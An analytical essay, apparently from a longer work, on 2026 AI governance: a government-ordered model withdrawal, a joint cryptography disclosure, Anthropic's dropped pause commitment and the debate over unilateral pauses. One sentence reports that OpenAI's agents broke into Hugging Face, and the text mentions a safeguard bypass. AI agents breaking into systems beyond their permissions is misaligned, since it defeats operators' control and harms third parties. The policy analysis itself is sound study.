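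Someone with the authority to stop an AI deployment can do so quickly, as the United States showed in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, and the company had 90 minutes to act, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities.

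Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and had restored access worldwide by 1 July. If the order was a mistake, it took less than three weeks to undo. But the order took a product off the market and did nothing to stop Anthropic from training a more powerful model. The government had also used a power meant for controlling exports. Perez found binding requirements for stopping AI in only seven of forty laws and other governance documents, and none of the forty fully covered when a system may start again.

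### Two companies with a dangerous secret

In December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Publishing the details too soon could have helped attackers, but keeping everything secret could have left banks, governments and ordinary users relying on weak protection until someone less scrupulous found the same weaknesses.

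The companies reported the weaknesses to the United States government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and urged a faster move to newer standards. Three days later, the companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They did not name the affected algorithms or reveal their methods, but said that the newer standards did not share the weaknesses. Both companies moved up their own switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

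Splitting the disclosure was a good way to reduce both errors, because defenders mainly need to know that they should switch and what to switch to, while attackers mainly need the method. Either company could have published alone, and agreeing on a joint statement kept the more eager one from deciding for both.

Both errors remain to some extent. Once a weakness is announced, attackers know it is worth looking for, while people who rely on the affected systems can't tell how exposed they are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies didn't say whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected. The official warnings were confusing too. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a notice, but three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement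 that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. These could both be true, since a weakness that is hard to exploit today still threatens secrets that must last for decades.

Outsiders can't judge whether the consultation was quick enough, because the companies say only that they found the weaknesses in "recent months" and won't publish the exact dates. Secrecy probably delays rediscovery for only a limited time. Suppose five other groups could find the same weaknesses, and each has a 3% chance of doing so in any month. Then there is a 60% chance that at least one will succeed within six months, and a 99.6% chance within three years. If those numbers are anywhere near right, speeding up the switch matters more than guarding the method.

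Consulting the government followed the norm of deferring to existing institutions, but it gave one country's officials a large say in something that affects everyone who uses the internet. The NSA also has mixed motives, because it both breaks and protects codes. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA used a flaw in Windows for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Hackers stole the tool built on that flaw, and in 2017 others used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. This time the NSA publicly called for a faster switch.

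The discoveries also raised the question of whether such research should slow down. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that it shouldn't. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports delaying the release of dangerous details while defenders prepare, but not delaying the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

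That is a strong argument for looking for weaknesses, because they exist whether or not anyone looks. It is a weaker argument for building more powerful models to find them. A model that finds one weakness may find others, and someone could steal it. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards against their use in new attacks.

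The argument is weaker still as a reason to keep developing dangerous AI in general. If a company stops building a dangerous AI system, that system won't exist unless someone else builds it, whereas a flaw in encryption is still there after the company stops looking for it.

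## The 2026 dispute over whether one AI company should stop alone

A company that fears where AI is heading can stop its own work instead of sabotaging a rival or leaking a secret. A unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops its frontier AI development without waiting for the others, needs nobody else's consent. Stopping the whole field is harder because every leading developer has to join, so the one least convinced of the danger can block it. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said the field should slow down, and by November people who largely agreed about the danger were arguing over whether one company should stop first.

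### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that promise.

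Anthropic explains why in the latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The danger depends on what every developer does. If one stopped to improve its safety while others continued without strong measures, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. On this reasoning, a careful company's pause does good only if the careless ones join it, so the most careless developer can in effect veto it.

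Williams and Freund report a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Reaching a new capability level would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it had reached one. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because from the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

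Williams and Freund never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and it might have spurred others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable won't have the same effect if the company carries on anyway.

The rewrite also changed Anthropic's default. The company used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody can tell how careful the competitors are. Suppose the chance that all of them are plainly careful is 10%, the chance that one is plainly careless is 30%, and the chance that the evidence is unclear is 60%. A company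 that waits unless a competitor is plainly careless will wait 70% of the time, while one that waits only if all of them are plainly careful will wait 10% of the time.

### When Anthropic would still wait

Appendix A of the policy contains two promises to delay, both dependent on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress with more acceleration to come. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, so the company may already be near that threshold.

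If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make the same argument, it will hold back until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

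Anthropic makes a weaker promise for cases where a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It promises to make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but not necessarily to delay anything.

None of this obliges Anthropic to wait when even one careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that most worries people who want a pause. If there are four competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of showing that it is careful, the chance that all four do so is only 41%. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment at the time.

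### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development. A day earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had argued that no single lab or company should decide the pace. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, and it thought a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries.

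The next call came in July, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

By early September, AI executives and researchers increasingly felt "they can't safely slow" the race "on their own", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Then, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

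Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) set out the most detailed plan. It committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, the only step in the plan that Anthropic would take alone. Amodei also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a similar understanding with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, saying that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

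Others refused even that. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said each company was responsible for making sure its technology was safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, told a conference "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

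Zuckerberg accepted that companies might pause over safety concerns and expected demand to push them towards safety, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). So he was content for any company to stop by itself, though he refused to coordinate a slowdown with the executives who most wanted one and wanted to do it together.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

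In November the argument moved outside the companies, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, which stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. As Alexander describes them, supporters of SURA think that a company worried about alignment must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. They also think that its worried employees should quit, whatever their jobs and however much better the company is than its competitors, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects others to carry on.

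Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Companies that take alignment seriously race to build as long a lead as possible. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

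According to Mowshowitz, Alexander mainly argues that steps that help Plan A, a global pause, can hurt Plan C, the fallback. If the pause fails, a careful company that has stopped will have lost its lead and its most worried employees. Alexander thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C, so he sees a unilateral stop as giving up a good chance of success under that plan for a small increase in the odds of a global pause. He suspects that stopping alone might even make a global pause less likely.

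Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, takes Alexander's side. Decker argues that monitoring a model closely or delaying a risky training run takes money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, which makes an immediate stop look less urgent. The post discloses that Mechanize, Inc. sponsored it.

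### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments as well. Staff on that work would move to alignment research and products. If others didn't pause in response, the company would resume training.

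The company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everyone. It could adapt the terms later as others joined.

Irving doubts that it would be even easier for every company to promise to pause if the others do. To act on such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors would stop, and companies seldom act on evidence like that.

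Irving's plan has a similar difficulty after the pause begins, since the company must decide whether anyone has followed. If a rival announces a slowdown but keeps some experiments going, executives who want to resume can say that the pause has failed. The company could reduce this problem by announcing beforehand how long it would wait and what would count as following. But when the evidence is unclear, companies that have only promised to pause keep training, whereas a company that has already paused stays paused until someone decides to restart.

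Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants something similar on a larger scale. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the concern is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

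### Two objections to racing carefully

Mowshowitz starts from the view that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He accepts what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may fail and the fallback matters. But he thinks what is true for the world as a whole may not be true for each person or company. The world needs some people working on each plan, but that doesn't settle what one more engineer should do. He expects that sensible forms of stopping and speaking out would, on balance, help even the fallback, though he isn't sure.

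Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the fallback on moral grounds. In the 2010s Alexander had written that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for both, such as violence and rhetoric. Buterin argues that racing to build powerful AI first, on the grounds that one is the good guy, is the kind of method Alexander used to warn against. He finds the careful version of the plan far more thoughtful than the openly nationalistic one, but thinks they are the same in practice.

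The fallback is effectively a form of the benevolent preemption described earlier. If five companies each follow the plan, they end up in an ordinary race.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he favours bargains that leave everyone better off. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree. This is a fair answer to the charge that he wants to win at any cost, but he doesn't say here what a company should do about a rival that is just as sure of its own good intentions.

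### When everyone wants a pause and nobody stops

In the basic model of the veto problem, an intervention has one true value, and each actor estimates it honestly. A pause is different because it is worth more when more companies join. One company stopping alone may achieve little or even do harm, while all of them stopping could be worth a great deal.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would keep going even if it knew all the others had stopped, because it could then win. Anthropic's June statement fits an assurance game, in which each player would stop if the others verifiably did.

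Suppose there are five companies. Each gains 6 from a pause that all five join, but loses 2 if it pauses and any of the others doesn't. A company should pause only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other four will all do so, which takes about 71% confidence in each. If every company has 60% confidence in each of the others, none of them will pause, even though all five want the pause and nobody has vetoed it.

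If one company stops first, each of the remaining four needs only three others to join it, and the confidence it needs in each falls from 71% to 63%. Companies with only 60% confidence in each other still wouldn't stop, unless the first company's sacrifice also convinced them that others are serious.

An agreement that took effect only once all five had signed would work much better, because a company that signed would lose nothing if another refused. But Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Zuckerberg cited liability and competition when he declined to join the September push, and that the plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four rivals now make the same argument. A unilateral pause avoids this problem because it requires no agreement with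 competitors.

The companies also have money at stake, so their statements aren't the honest estimates the model assumes. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown could help the leader keep its position, just as a faster race helps a company that sells chips. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but thinks the industry shouldn't police itself.

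A company gives up much more by stopping than by calling for a slowdown, so stopping is stronger evidence of what it believes. Suppose a company that sincerely fears a catastrophe would call for a slowdown 90% of the time, and one that merely expects to profit would do so 60% of the time. Hearing the call should raise an outsider's estimate that the company is sincere only from 50% to 60%. If the sincere company would pause 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, seeing a pause should raise the estimate from 50% to 94%.

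### How much a pause would have to achieve

Most of the November dispute comes down to a comparison between what a company's pause adds to the chance of a global one and what it takes away from the fallback. Let p be the chance of a global pause if the company keeps going, and d the amount by which stopping would raise it. Let G be the chance that things go well under a global pause. If there is no global pause, let the chance be F if the company has stayed in the race and F′ if it has stopped. Stopping is the better choice if:

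d > (1 − p)(F − F′) / (G − F′)

In the table, p is 10% and G is 80%. The other figures are also invented, but they show how much depends on the type of pause and the value of the lead.

| What the company does | Chance of a good outcome without a global pause, if it kept going | The same chance, if it had stopped | Rise in the chance of a global pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
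| Stops for good and gives up a useful lead | 50% | 40% | 22.5 points |
| Stops, but soon resumes if nobody follows | 50% | 48% | 5.6 points |
| Stops for good and gives up a lead too short to help much | 42% | 40% | 4.5 points |

Alexander's argument is convincing in the first row, because a single company's pause is unlikely to triple the chance of a global one. Irving's version requires an increase about a quarter as large. If Mowshowitz is right that sensible forms of stopping also help the fallback, F′ is higher than F, and a company should stop even if this doesn't change the chance of a global pause.

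### Would others follow?

Other companies do copy Anthropic when copying requires little of them. Williams and Freund count eleven that adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first one. When Amodei promised in September to let evaluators into Anthropic, OpenAI made the same promise within days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes trying to speed this up by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them.

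But giving an evaluator a desk and a laptop costs very little compared with stopping a training run, and no leading company has yet tested whether others would follow it into a pause. Companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. Williams and Freund worried that some would use the end of Anthropic's pause commitment as an excuse to do so.

Mowshowitz thinks people who leave the labs and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. The timing in September fits, since the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic four days before the big labs endorsed a slower pace. But Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees had also signed the July statement by then, so the resignation may only have brought forward a change that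 was already coming.

China is a harder case. Lifland hopes that an American pause would show China that the United States was serious, while Amodei objects to pausing partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which shows some willingness to talk but falls far short of an agreement to stop.

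### What a company loses by stopping

Anthropic's claim that it would lose influence has some merit. Amodei argues that a company can do more to move others towards better safety practices when it is in the lead, but he also admits that leading speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he says that a company that isn't leading can still set an example, though a less powerful one. If so, Anthropic would keep some influence if it fell behind.

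Under Irving's plan the company would lose even less, because it could keep its staff and improve its products after it stopped frontier training. Quitting, by contrast, could leave decisions about dangerous systems to people who worry less about them.

One piece of indirect evidence is that Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models for almost three weeks after a government order in June 2026, and in September Karpf still described it as winning the race. So a leading company can survive a short interruption in its business. But Anthropic could continue its research throughout, whereas a pause in frontier training would interrupt the work that keeps it ahead.

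The loss also depends on how long a company waits. A three-month trial pause could erase a company's whole lead if its rivals are two months behind, but only a quarter of it if they are a year behind. A pause meant to persuade other companies has to last long enough for them to respond, unlike an emergency stop to one training run.

### How much time the fallback could buy

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) distinguishes three things that people need in order to develop AI safely: safety progress, the ability to make new capabilities safe; risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous they are; and capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

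Restraint helps only to the extent that people use the extra time to make progress on safety and evaluate risks. In the meantime, people go without the benefits AI would have brought, and developers who show no restraint may gain ground.

Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight" and believes that even another year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

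Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down in the United States wouldn't be enough without an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly.

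Both estimates are much longer than the lead Anthropic may have. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes the company's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, using its lead for alignment research, and then gambling on a pivotal act. CA23 argues that this lead would be less than a month. That is at most a twelfth of the shortest period Amodei had in mind, although much faster AI research might allow more safety work each month.

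Alexander's fallback relies on a shared lead, which would be longer if the closest competitors joined the agreement. But those companies would have to agree on the final pause. If there are three of them and each has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is 51%. They would also have to make this decision when breaking the agreement would be most profitable.

A short lead weakens Alexander's case in another way. If Anthropic's lead would allow only a few weeks of safety work, the company would give up little of the fallback by pausing, as in the table's bottom row. The argument for Anthropic to keep racing therefore depends on its lead being long enough to be useful.

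### Which mistake would last longer

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks stopping AI too little would be far worse than stopping it too much. She is baffled by the worry that a pause might never end, and compares it to a person on fire not wanting anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as useful as they say. She also thinks involving the public isn't very dangerous.

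wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears exactly what Grace dismisses. On this view, AI is advancing quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and a pause would probably scare them off. Progress would then depend on the much slower improvement of computer chips. Never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because people would go on dying as they always have.

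History gives some support to both views. American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and within a year were planning how to resume it. But after the last Apollo landing in December 1972, nobody walked on the Moon for more than fifty years, even though people knew how to get there. AI is more like recombinant DNA than the Moon landings in one important respect, because companies expect to make a lot of money from it. That favours Grace's view, although investors who had been through one pause might demand a higher return in case of another.

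If a permanent pause were as bad as extinction, a pause would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more percentage points than its own chance of becoming permanent. Someone who puts that chance at 2% should accept a pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 15%. If they put it at 30%, they should refuse, because even eliminating the 20% risk wouldn't be enough.

This argument concerns a pause by the whole field. If only one company stops, AI development continues and most investors have little reason to leave. Wrongly stopping could still be hard to undo, because the company might never regain its lead, but it can restart training whenever it likes. If continuing led to a catastrophe that a pause would have prevented, that mistake would be permanent.

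If the whole field stopped, the rule for restarting would matter as much as the rule for stopping. If lifting the pause required everyone's consent, the most worried company could keep it going indefinitely, as with the sanctions on Iraq.
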